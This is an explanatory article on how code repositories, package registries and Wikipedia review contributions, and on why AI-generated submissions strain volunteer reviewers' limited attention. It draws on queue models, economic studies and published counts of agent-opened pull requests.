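# Unverified AI-generated contributions in shared code and on Wikipedia

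## What are shared code and knowledge commons, and who checks what goes into them?

A commons is a resource that anyone may use and many people maintain together. Open-source software is one example, because its developers publish the code for anyone to read, copy and change. Another is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Both depend on contributions from outsiders, such as code changes, bug reports, ready-made packages, articles and single edits. These often come from people whom nobody in the project has met, and someone has to check whether each contribution is correct.

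Language models can write a plausible code change or article in seconds, and submissions have grown, but a limited number of people, many of them volunteers, still do most of the checking. Whether unchecked AI-written material builds up in the commons depends on what happens to a contribution after it is submitted, which differs considerably between code repositories, package registries and Wikipedia.

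### From pull request to merge

Suppose a user of a small date library, code that other programs use to count days, finds that it miscounts in leap years. The library's code is kept in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every change to them, usually on a hosting platform such as GitHub. The user does not have permission to change the repository, so they fix the error in a copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the fix to the shared code. A maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes, then either merges the pull request into the shared code or closes it.

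Software usually checks a proposed change before a maintainer does. Many projects have automatic tests, small programs that feed the code a known input and compare the result with the right answer, and the platform can run them on every proposed change. Where a project makes such checks compulsory, all of them must pass before anyone can merge, according to GitHub's *About branch protection rules*. But a test only covers what its author thought of. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) point out in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that a model can write tests with the same mistaken assumptions as the code being tested, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. They suggest also running the new test on the old code, where a real test for the leap-year bug should fail.

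A maintainer then reads the changed lines. Besides checking whether the code works, maintainers consider its fit with the project's design and conventions, and the contributor's reputation and willingness to answer questions, according to earlier research summarised in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). The paper takes as its baseline a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects, from before AI coding tools. The merge rate in that study, meaning the share of pull requests that maintainers accepted, was about 85%.

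None of this review is automatic, and much of it is optional. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a reviewer's request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has turned on a rule requiring this, and that owners and administrators can merge without any approving review. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and an approval by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count towards a required review. But a project with one active maintainer may have nobody else to ask for a review. The record of a merge shows that somebody with the right to merge did so, but not how closely anyone read the code.

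### From upload to download

Most programmers who use the date library never open its repository. They get it from a package registry, a public service from which programs download ready-made code, such as npm for the JavaScript language or PyPI for Python. The maintainer uploads a new version with the leap-year fix, and other people's software can download it soon afterwards.

No one at the registry has the maintainer's job of checking code before it is accepted. Anyone with an account can publish, and npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* recommends testing a package first but doesn't require it. Under its terms of use, npm "may, but does not promise to, review content", and users download packages at their own risk. The terms' examples of unacceptable content include malware and packages that exist only to reserve a name, but not code that gives wrong answers.

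In 2026, npm made two changes that moved some checking ahead of release. In May, GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced staged publishing, which lets a new version wait in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. That maintainer belongs to the package's own team, so the step helps against a thief with a stolen password but does little about an author's honest mistake. Since July, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm has also scanned new packages before anyone can install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The scan looks for malicious code, so it would not catch the leap-year bug.

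PyPI relies more on checks after publication. In 2025, users created more than 130,000 new projects there and uploaded 3.9 million files, according to PyPI (2025). *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found that some of PyPI's own malware checks flagged harmless packages more often than malicious ones. The arrangement that worked was for outside security researchers to scan the registry and report what they found.

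An attack in 2026 shows how quickly that arrangement can catch a problem, and how far the problem can spread first. Attackers used a leaked access token to publish password-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then people and programs had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI now advises users to set a "cooldown", a delay of a few days before their software accepts any new version, so that others have time to find problems. The advice assumes that someone is looking, which is a fair assumption for malware in a well-known package but much less so for a wrong calculation in an obscure one.

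### From edit to patrol

On Wikipedia an edit to an existing article usually appears at once. The checks around it work at four speeds, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research task on the public work tracker of Wikipedia's developers, sets out:

- Filters stop some edits before publication, if they match a known pattern of spam or vandalism.
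- Bots undo others, often within seconds.
- Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes, or a list of articles they care about, catch more within minutes.
- Slow patrolling takes days: an editor comes across the damage while reading, or while looking into a user who has caused trouble elsewhere.

A few bad edits survive all these checks until someone finds them by chance, perhaps years later. Some language editions of Wikipedia instead show certain edits to readers only after a patroller has approved them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, a study of 17 editions, notes critics' objections that this approach discourages newcomers and creates extra work for experienced editors.

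Whole new articles get closer attention. On the English edition, volunteers called new page patrollers look at each one unless its creator has earned an exemption. The article is live in the meantime, but Wikipedia asks search engines to leave it out until a patroller has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. One example in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google* is an article on the Nova Scotia Guard, which a user created on 1 July 2025 and a patroller reviewed on 6 September. Without that review, it would still have become eligible for search results a few weeks later. To pass, a page need not be perfect, "just not entirely unsuitable for inclusion", according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol.

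Newer editors can instead submit a draft to a queue called Articles for Creation, where an experienced editor reviews it before it becomes an article. The reviewer accepts the draft, declines it with a reason so that the author can try again, or rejects the subject for good. Drafts that nobody has edited for six months go to deletion. In 2024, 12,209 drafts became articles and administrators deleted 104,986 draft pages, including drafts their authors had abandoned, according to figures compiled by Samwalton9-WMF (2025) in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process...*.

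### What "unverified" means

An unverified contribution is one that no competent person and no adequate automatic check has tested for correctness, whoever or whatever wrote it. People often confuse being unverified with being AI-written, bad, or malicious. Four cases show how these differ.

| Contribution | AI-written? | Verified? | Low quality? | Malicious? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bug fix from a model, which the sender read, ran and tested | Yes | Yes | No | No |
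| Code that a programmer typed and merged without running it, and that nobody else read | No | No | Unknown | No |
| A correct paragraph from a model, with a reference to a book that does not exist | Yes | No | Reads well, but the reference is false | No |
| A backdoor, code that secretly lets an attacker into other people's machines | Either | No | Often well made | Yes |

Baltes and colleagues use a bug fix as their running example. The contributor checks the changed lines by hand, explains what they should do and adds a test that would catch the bug if it came back. This work counts as verification, but it can be hard for researchers to detect because the repository's history may not record it. A pull request without a recorded review is a warning sign, although some contributors will have tested such changes carefully on their own computers.

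The programmer's unread code may be flawless. "Unverified" describes what anyone has found out about a contribution, and its quality is a further matter.

A patroller who reads only the paragraph citing the invented book will find nothing wrong, since every statement in it is true. The problem appears only when somebody looks for the book. On Wikipedia, the reference is part of the contribution because readers use it to check the rest, so a paragraph with a false reference fails review even if its statements are true. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, describes a similar standard in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Its staff did not regard the use of AI as a problem in itself, as long as the content was accurate. Wikipedia's later ban on AI-written text is based on how the text was produced, rather than on its accuracy.

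A contribution is malicious because of what its contributor intends. The people who poisoned the LiteLLM releases may well have tested their code carefully, and it did what they wanted. But code in a commons is correct only if it does what its users have reason to expect, and nobody had checked the releases for that. Attackers also try to get past checks, so a test that is adequate for honest mistakes can be useless against a backdoor.

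"AI slop" is a popular label for low-quality AI output that people send to others without care. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and looked for the reasons. In 67 cases, maintainers complained that the sender had not shown any sign of testing the change. In 117, they said only that it looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason. A count of slop therefore reflects maintainers' judgments and should not be read as the number of unverified contributions.

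### Attention is what runs out

The best-known argument about commons comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who used the example of a shared pasture in 1968. Each herder gains by adding another cow, but all the herders share the loss of grass, and together they ruin the pasture. This does not literally apply to code or text, because ten million people can download the date library without using it up.

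Reviewers' time is limited, and an hour that a maintainer spends on one pull request can't be spent on another. Baltes and colleagues therefore treat reviewer capacity, the time and expertise available to assess contributions, as the resource that can be overused, like the grass in a shared pasture. The contributor gets the credit for a quick submission, while someone else has to review it. They cite one software team in which six reviewers faced 30 pull requests a day. Such overuse is not inevitable. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that kept shared resources going for a long time by setting and enforcing their own rules, but in this case the rules would have to protect the reviewers' time.

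The effort of contributing used to screen out some bad contributions. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how, in the early days, a newcomer who wanted to send a change to a mailing list had to subscribe, learn the customs, format the change correctly and argue for it. Most people who did all this had at least engaged with the project, but plenty of bad code still arrived, and the barrier also kept out people with something to offer.

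The checking can depend on very few people. In September 2022, when 750 to 1,000 articles a day were entering the English Wikipedia's feed of new pages, the backlog of unreviewed pages began to shrink. MB, Novem Linguae and Kudpung (2022), three past and present coordinators of the patrol that reviews them, attributed this to a single reviewer who had returned after months away with burnout. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a website for programmers, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer. With a handful of volunteers and outside reporters, that engineer handled over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within a day.

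A shortage of reviewers' attention may delay good work as well as let bad work through. Samwalton9-WMF found that the share of drafts reviewers accepted rose from about 16% to about 31% during a November 2023 campaign to clear the draft queue. The reviewers' explanation was that in ordinary months they put off long and complicated drafts, including good ones, and that the campaign gave them the energy to tackle these.

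AI tools already supply some of the missing attention by commenting on pull requests. Baltes and colleagues respond that people have to check those comments too, and that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a human must approve any part of each one. Their argument is sound under that condition, but a project could instead let a tool accept or refuse changes alone. The concern would then be the tool's error rate, and Baltes and colleagues would allow this only where a project has measured that rate and found it acceptable.

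### Refused work and accumulated work

The harm a contribution can do depends on whether it is merged. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers, bots and occasionally the contributors themselves closed 97.9% of the 1,786 pull requests without merging them, half of those within about six hours. Eleven were merged. The rest took up time and patience but did not change the code. How much time they took is uncertain, because a pull request that stayed open for six hours may have been read in one minute. The study found pull requests by the labels maintainers had given them, so even a larger sample could not include a bad change that a maintainer mistook for a good one.

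A wrong calculation in a date library stays there until somebody notices, and every program that installs the library inherits it. Unchecked edits also accumulate on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement*, a 2025 report on Wikimedia Phabricator, found that 68% of the changes users made to Swedish Wikipedia in October 2024 were still unreviewed. Most of these had low risk scores from a model that estimates how likely editors are to undo a change, but a noticeable share of the unreviewed changes on the German and Polish editions scored as riskier. Clearing a backlog can take years. The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that editors of the English edition had marked over 314,000 articles as having no sources fifteen years ago, and that about 39,000 remained by early 2026, after repeated campaigns.

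A rise in submissions is therefore evidence about the load on reviewers. Finding out whether the commons have got worse requires examining the merged code, published packages and live articles. Submissions and accepted contributions sometimes rise together. Samwalton9-WMF estimated that monthly submissions to Wikipedia's draft queue in 2025 were about 23% above their earlier average, while the share that reviewers accepted hardly changed. Reviewers had more work and the encyclopedia gained more new articles, but these numbers don't show whether reviewers read the additional submissions as closely as before.

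## Why does checking fall behind when writing becomes cheap?

A basic model of a review queue needs three numbers: the submissions that arrive each week (s), the hours one review takes (c) and the hours reviewers have each week (H). Reviewers can handle H/c submissions a week, so whenever more than that arrive, the weekly growth of the backlog is

s − H/c

Suppose the volunteers behind the date library have a total of 20 hours a week for reviews, and each review takes half an hour. They can handle 40 submissions a week. AI tools raise the number of submissions without adding volunteers. If 60 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 20 a week, or 1,040 a year. Even at 44 a week, the backlog would reach 208 after a year.

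Real backlogs rarely grow at a steady rate, because people react to them. Contributors give up, maintainers close old submissions unread, and reviewers hurry. If reviewers hurry, the queue can look healthy even though they are checking less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer's hours stayed the same, human time per pull request had to fall by about half to keep the queue from growing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share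 that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but reversals miss many defects. The company could also assign staff to review, which a volunteer project can't do.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure for automation in general. Computing power makes work cheaper to produce, but checking stays expensive because experts are scarce and mistakes take time to show. People are tempted to use the work without waiting for it to be checked.

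### Review time per useful contribution

If a share q of submissions are useful, reviewers go through an average of 1/q submissions to find a useful one. At c hours per review, that takes c/q hours. With half-hour reviews, it takes one hour when half the submissions are useful (q = 0.5) and five hours when a tenth are (q = 0.1).

Suppose the date library used to get 40 submissions a week, 20 of them useful, and now gets another 160 that are useless. Reviewers who work in order of arrival still get through 40 a week, but only about four of those are useful. Good contributors are sending as much as before, but most of their work is stuck in the queue.

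A correct submission can still be useless. For example, a second accurate report of the same bug usually adds nothing. Baltes and colleagues cite a complaint from Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, that different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs to the project's security list.

The c/q formula applies only when a useless submission takes as long to review as a useful one. If a reviewer can instead recognise and close a useless one in five minutes, then at q = 0.1, finding one useful contribution takes 75 minutes (five minutes for each of nine useless submissions, plus thirty for the useful one) rather than five hours. Review time therefore depends heavily on how fast reviewers can tell the two apart, and AI has made them harder to distinguish.

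### What effort used to show

Economists use the word "signal" for something visible that stands in for a quality people can't observe directly. A signal works if people who have the quality can send it more easily than people who lack it. A clear explanation of the leap-year bug used to signal understanding, because someone who understood the bug could write it in ten minutes, while someone who didn't would have to study the code first. Now that a language model can write it for either of them, the explanation no longer shows that the contributor understands the bug.

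The best measurements of this loss come from hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelance platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that workers' effort had become a weaker predictor of how well they tailored their applications, even in applications written without the platform's own AI tool. Effort was already a fairly weak signal before language models, since workers spent under two minutes on more than three-quarters of applications.

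Code reviewers describe a similar loss. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who compared their work now with their work before AI-assisted coding, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One interviewee used to review lightly when a colleague had a good record, but now checked every change as closely as an intern's. In the model, this raises c even for trusted contributors.

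Polished text may now count against a submission. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, and 64.9% said that a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. If a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged passed its automatic tests, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation when a human had written it, and 19.7% when an AI had. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated this gap. Respondents mostly wanted evidence that a person had tested the change and would look after it, and few rejected work simply because an AI had written it.

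### Why people send so much

A merged pull request can benefit its author outside the project, because GitHub displays contributors' pictures on project pages and a graph of daily contributions on each user's profile, and recruiters look at both. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a user with almost no activity since 2018 who suddenly sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments, all made with the AI model Claude. The corrections were right, but Neil closed the pull requests, suspecting that they were meant to improve the sender's profile and seeing no material benefit to the project. Security reports also earn the finder public credit and sometimes a cash payment, called a bug bounty.

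If more employers start relying on work histories instead of cover letters, as those on the freelance platform did, a record of merged changes will become more valuable just as it becomes easier to produce.

Developers often blame such rewards. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. Incentives and corporate pressures were the most common topic, appearing in about a quarter of the posts that touched on any of the study's themes. But the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop", which selects for people who were already annoyed, so the figure is weak evidence about developers in general.

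The tragedy-of-the-commons argument explains why reasonable people would overload reviewers. Suppose a developer values a merged change as much as ten hours of their own time. If writing it takes four hours, sending it is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If a model cuts the work to six minutes, that threshold falls to 1%. The developer's calculation leaves out the reviewer's half hour, which is what economists call an externality, a burden that falls on someone else. Baltes and colleagues point out that it can also fall on people outside the review, such as the maintainer who later has to track down a fault or the beginner who copies a broken tutorial.

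The comparison with Hardin's pasture is imperfect. His herders suffered from the overgrazing themselves, whereas someone who sends one change to each of a hundred projects loses very little when one of them stops answering, so the incentives are worse in this respect. On the other hand, maintainers can refuse outside contributions, and some projects now refuse all of them. This saves reviewers' time but also loses the useful contributions.

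### A model in which maintainers lose their rewards

So far H has stayed fixed, but *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why it might shrink. "Vibe coding" here means letting an AI agent choose and assemble open-source packages, often without the user reading their documentation or contacting their maintainers. The paper's mathematical model of the open-source economy has no review queue, but it describes what maintainers get in return for their work.

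In the model, a developer puts work into building a package before knowing how good it will be, then shares it if the expected reward outweighs the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward depends on the number of users. Each user picks a package and decides whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. AI makes existing packages easier to use, which also makes new ones easier to build. The crucial assumption is that, in the long run, only direct users bring maintainers any reward, such as through paid support or reputation. If 70% of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls by 70%.

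The table shows what the paper's formulas give at that 70% level, using its preferred values and the lower of its two estimates of how readily users switch to AI.

| Change compared with no vibe coding | Short run: only developers use AI | Long run: users also switch to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
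| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

Cheaper development makes up for little of the lost reward. It lowers building costs by about 12%, which would offset a fall in reward of about 11%. For as many projects to start as before, either maintainers would need to get at least 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences, or AI users would have to bring in nearly as much as direct users do.

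The paper's main real-world example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, while downloads kept rising. That fits the mechanism, but Tailwind sold products through its documentation, and many maintainers never earned money that way.

The model also holds the cost of documentation and maintenance fixed, though AI tools can help with both. In the paper's formula, the number of shared packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by that cost. If the cost fell by 70% along with the reward, the number of packages would not change. The long-run column is therefore best read as a warning about projects that depend on direct contact with users. The review queue is at risk even if nobody sends more submissions. If the date library's volunteers cut their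 time from 20 hours to 15, they can handle 30 submissions a week instead of 40.

### Doesn't AI make reviewing cheaper too?

This is the main objection to the argument, and it could be decisive in the model. The backlog stops growing when c is no more than H/s. With 20 hours and 60 submissions a week, that means reviews must take 20 minutes or less. A tool that cut them from 30 minutes to 15 would therefore stop the backlog from growing. If submissions then doubled to 120 a week, the backlog would grow again unless reviews took ten minutes or less.

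Reviewers can have enough time even if people must still check part of every contribution, as Baltes and colleagues expect. If tools did everything except a five-minute human check, the date library could handle 240 submissions a week. Keeping up depends on whether the review time per submission, c, falls as fast as the number of submissions, s, rises, and on whether five minutes is enough for a competent check.

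The evidence so far on whether AI helps reviewers keep up is discouraging but not conclusive. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked about its effects, 68% said it made their reviews faster and 78% said it made them better. Yet developers who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This suggests that reviewers can fall behind even when they feel AI has made them faster. But the difference is probably because developers with the longest queues are the first to turn to AI, and the survey doesn't show how they would have managed without it.

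AI review can also improve the result without saving any time. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that AI reviewers often find another problem or two after people have no more objections. His project uses them in addition to human review, which makes the checking better but leaves someone with extra comments to deal with.

Maintainers seem more likely to save time when they reorganise their work around the tools. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, who has long experience of reviewing changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends that maintainers take over a promising pull request and have an AI agent finish it, instead of waiting weeks for the contributor to respond. ezyang also recommends returning unclear submissions without trying to puzzle them out. Maintainers could also sort submissions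 before anyone reads them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested this on 33,707 pull requests from AI agents, using features visible at the start, such as file types and the size of the change. The 20% of pull requests that the method flagged included 69% of those that demanded the most effort. Maintainers could quickly reject the flagged pull requests, but they would lose some good work, because some demanding changes are worth the effort.

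Raising the useful share of submissions, q, lets reviewers find more useful work in the same time, but it does not by itself shorten the queue, because q does not appear in s − H/c. Stenberg, of the curl project, says that false AI-written vulnerability reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but accurate ones were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and he was spending almost all his days on them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, which makes the same point, that code quality may improve but people still have to assess the added volume.

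Better submissions do shorten the queue if they also take less time to review, for instance because the sender has included a test that reproduces the bug. A project could also decide to accept some changes unread if their quality were high enough. If 99% of the date library's 60 weekly submissions were sound and the project merged them all without review, it would accept about 31 bad changes a year. Some projects might tolerate that, but it would be reckless for software that handles passwords.

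### What proof checkers can and can't take over

Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, which lets a computer check each step with almost no human effort. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether a professor or a language model wrote it. Ordinary software tests are much weaker because they try only some of the possible inputs.

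A proof can still establish the wrong thing. Suppose someone defines a leap year as any year divisible by four and proves in Lean that the date library's code follows this definition. The proof is valid, but the library will treat 1900 as a leap year, which is wrong because in the modern calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Someone who knows the calendar has to notice the error in the definition.

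People also have to decide what is worth keeping. In Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, automatic checks catch contributors who add new axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) or tamper with Lean itself, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025). Human reviewers consider whether a result is in the right place and fits the library's design, and maintainers have the final say. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes human review as the recent bottleneck in Mathlib's growth, even though Lean checks every proof.

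Other libraries have relaxed or reorganised the human part of checking. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes Physlib, a physics library with a separate section for contributions that have had a lighter review, and Tau Ceti, where AI contributors follow plans and review criteria that people wrote. *Lean Pool* (2026) goes furthest, presenting an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents expand and maintain, with the stated aim of letting people share new results as easily as possible. The archive can grow without waiting for a reviewer because Lean still rejects invalid proofs, though readers have to judge whether a theorem is interesting or means what its name suggests. Most open-source code has no such safeguard, since nobody has written down precisely what it is supposed to do. If its maintainers stop reading submissions, they also lose much of the check on correctness.

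## How many AI-written changes are sent to shared repositories?

In the queue model, reviewers' load depends on how many submissions arrive, and AI has clearly raised that number. In September 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out many steps by themselves) started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub. But most of these were probably in private repositories, where strangers can't contribute and reviewers are usually paid staff. For public projects, published figures range from about a third of pull requests to a few hundred pull requests a month across 10,000 projects, largely because researchers count different things.

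### GitHub's own count

The 40% figure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on its platform. The share was 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number. GitHub counts a pull request as agent-started if it detects that an agent wrote the first draft, even if a person rewrote the draft before anyone else saw it. GitHub misses agents that leave no trace, and Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the company therefore describes detected use as a minimum.

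The count of agent-started pull requests probably misses many AI-written changes. If the roughly 18 million pull requests that agents started in March were 17% of the total, there were about 90 million others. By September, the others had grown to as many as 165 million. Developers working without AI are unlikely to have raised their output by nearly 80% in six months, so many of those other pull requests probably involved AI too.

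Octoverse's activity totals generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes. Private work made up 81.5% of contributions on GitHub in 2025, as reported in It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025). If an engineer's agent opens ten pull requests a day in an employer's private repository, GitHub counts all ten, but no volunteer has to review them. Even in public repositories, many people open pull requests against their own projects and merge them themselves.

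GitHub sells coding agents, so it gains if customers come to see them as the normal way to write software. On the day it released the figures, it also launched Copilot Fusion, which picks an AI model for each step of a coding task, and a new way for business customers to pay for AI use (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests*). Outsiders can't check GitHub's numbers for private repositories.

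The growth in traffic is real, however, and has been expensive for GitHub. The company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Campbell (2026) reports in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that a new traffic peak in August caused capacity failures that led to an outage.

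Commits are a less reliable guide than pull requests. A commit is one saved step of work, and a pull request can contain several. GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. In the spring, GitHub's chief operating officer had put the number at 275 million a week, or about 1.2 billion a month, according to Claw Times (2026), a website that follows AI agents. These figures suggest that monthly commits grew sixfold in about half a year.

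The September 2025 count must have been below 1.5 billion. If both figures used the same method, commits would hardly have grown over the winter, while agents went from opening roughly 4 million pull requests a month to over 17 million. More likely, GitHub counted commits in two different ways. Its definitions seem to change. The 2025 Octoverse reported nearly 1 billion commits for the year, while the 2026 edition gives 12.9 billion for almost the same period.

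### Traces in public repositories

Anyone can search public repositories for signs of AI agents, because some agents open pull requests from their own accounts and others list themselves as co-author on each commit. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a website that tracks these signs, found them in 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled in late September 2026. At the end of October, Amplifying reported 21%. Much of that difference may be noise, since Amplifying warns that the site's larger estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between runs.

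In the week to 25 October, Amplifying attributed about 2.1 million public pull requests to six well-known agents. At that rate, they would open about 9 million a month, less than a tenth of the 110 million that GitHub reported for September. Amplifying misses some agents, so the true public share is probably higher, but most of GitHub's total must come from private repositories.

Declared AI use is lower in important open-source projects than in open source more broadly, but it is growing fast in both. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories and reports that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Over a year, 17,279 of their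 589,798 commits (2.93%) included a declaration of AI use. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

Results like these depend heavily on which signs the researcher looks for and where. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* gives a rate of 4.13% for the first half of 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found less than 1% for the same six months, but he looked for two kinds of declaration instead of four, and only in fifteen large projects.

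All these counts miss AI-written code that people submit as their own. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Some agents work through the developer's own account and leave no trace. Developers can turn off the line that names the AI as co-author. Maintainers often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can also remove the line.

Another way to look for hidden AI use is to study the wording of pull requests. In August 2026, Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026) quoted an analysis that sorted GitHub pull requests into eight groups by their wording. One group, full of words familiar to people who use coding agents, first appeared in 2026 and made up 45% of the previous month's pull requests that GitHub attributed to humans. This is good evidence that trace counts are too low, but it doesn't measure how much code AI wrote. Someone may write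 a fix by hand and ask a model only for the description, and people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary.

None of these figures isolates contributions from strangers. Activity across borders is a rough substitute that leaves out most of the work people do on their own projects. According to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026), the number of code uploads and pull requests that developers sent to public repositories in other economies grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If that rate continued for a year, the total increase would be 81%. Agent-opened pull requests grew much faster over the same winter.

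### Did popular projects receive more than expected?

Traces show how many people use agents, but not how many extra pull requests result, because some contributors would have sent the same change anyway. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the extra load. The title compares that load to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests.

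The researchers chose 294 repositories from a directory of projects that welcome newcomers. Each had at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and at least 100 contributions a year. The sample includes Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and Grafana, which draws charts from live data. Between January 2023 and December 2025, these projects received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues (bug reports and requests). The researchers left out accounts marked as bots.

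The researchers used data from 2023 and 2024 to fit a statistical model of the usual weekly level and variation. They then used the model to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed, and compared the forecast with what happened.

| Pull requests from | Weekly number compared with forecast | Merge rate compared with forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All contributors | +6.80% (520 more) | −1.06% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% (497 more) | −3.45% |
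| One-time contributors | +5.84% (25 more) | −18.18% |

A one-time contributor is someone who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a repository. The 18.18% is a relative fall, because maintainers were forecast to merge about half of these contributors' pull requests and merged about 41%. By a rough calculation from the same figures, one-time contributors sent 25 more pull requests a week than expected, but maintainers merged about 30 fewer. This is the study's most worrying result, since long-term contributors have to start with a first pull request.

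The increase in volume is much less dramatic than the title suggests. One-time contributors sent only about 6% of all the pull requests, and the 25 more they sent each week amount to one extra pull request per project every twelve weeks. Nearly all of the increase came from recurring contributors. Some of them may be sending several careless changes to the same project, but regular developers who had begun producing more with AI would look the same in the data.

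A few busy projects may also account for much of the increase. Kibana, a data-display tool from the software company Elastic, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The extra 181 equal about a third of the total excess for all 294 projects.

The forecast has no control group of similar projects that AI did not affect, so the estimated effect includes the influence of anything else that changed in 2025, such as the number of people on GitHub. The forecast is about 7,650 pull requests a week, almost the same as the average for the two previous years, so any growth already under way would also count as an effect of AI.

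To check for this, Afroz and colleagues ran a placebo test that treated January 2024 as the date of the change. AI contributions had not yet become a common complaint, so the test should have shown no effect. They found none for pull requests, which makes ordinary growth a less likely explanation, but they did find one for issues. Issues had evidently been changing before 2025, so the fact that projects received 8.12% fewer of them than forecast is weak evidence of an effect from AI. The researchers describe this test only for the overall figures, so it does not directly support the 18.18% fall among one-time contributors.

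The three merge-rate results are also hard to reconcile. The overall rate fell by less than either group's rate, although the mix of contributors hardly changed. The researchers forecast each series separately and gave busier repositories more weight, so the results need not add up exactly, but the mismatch is a reason to treat them as approximate.

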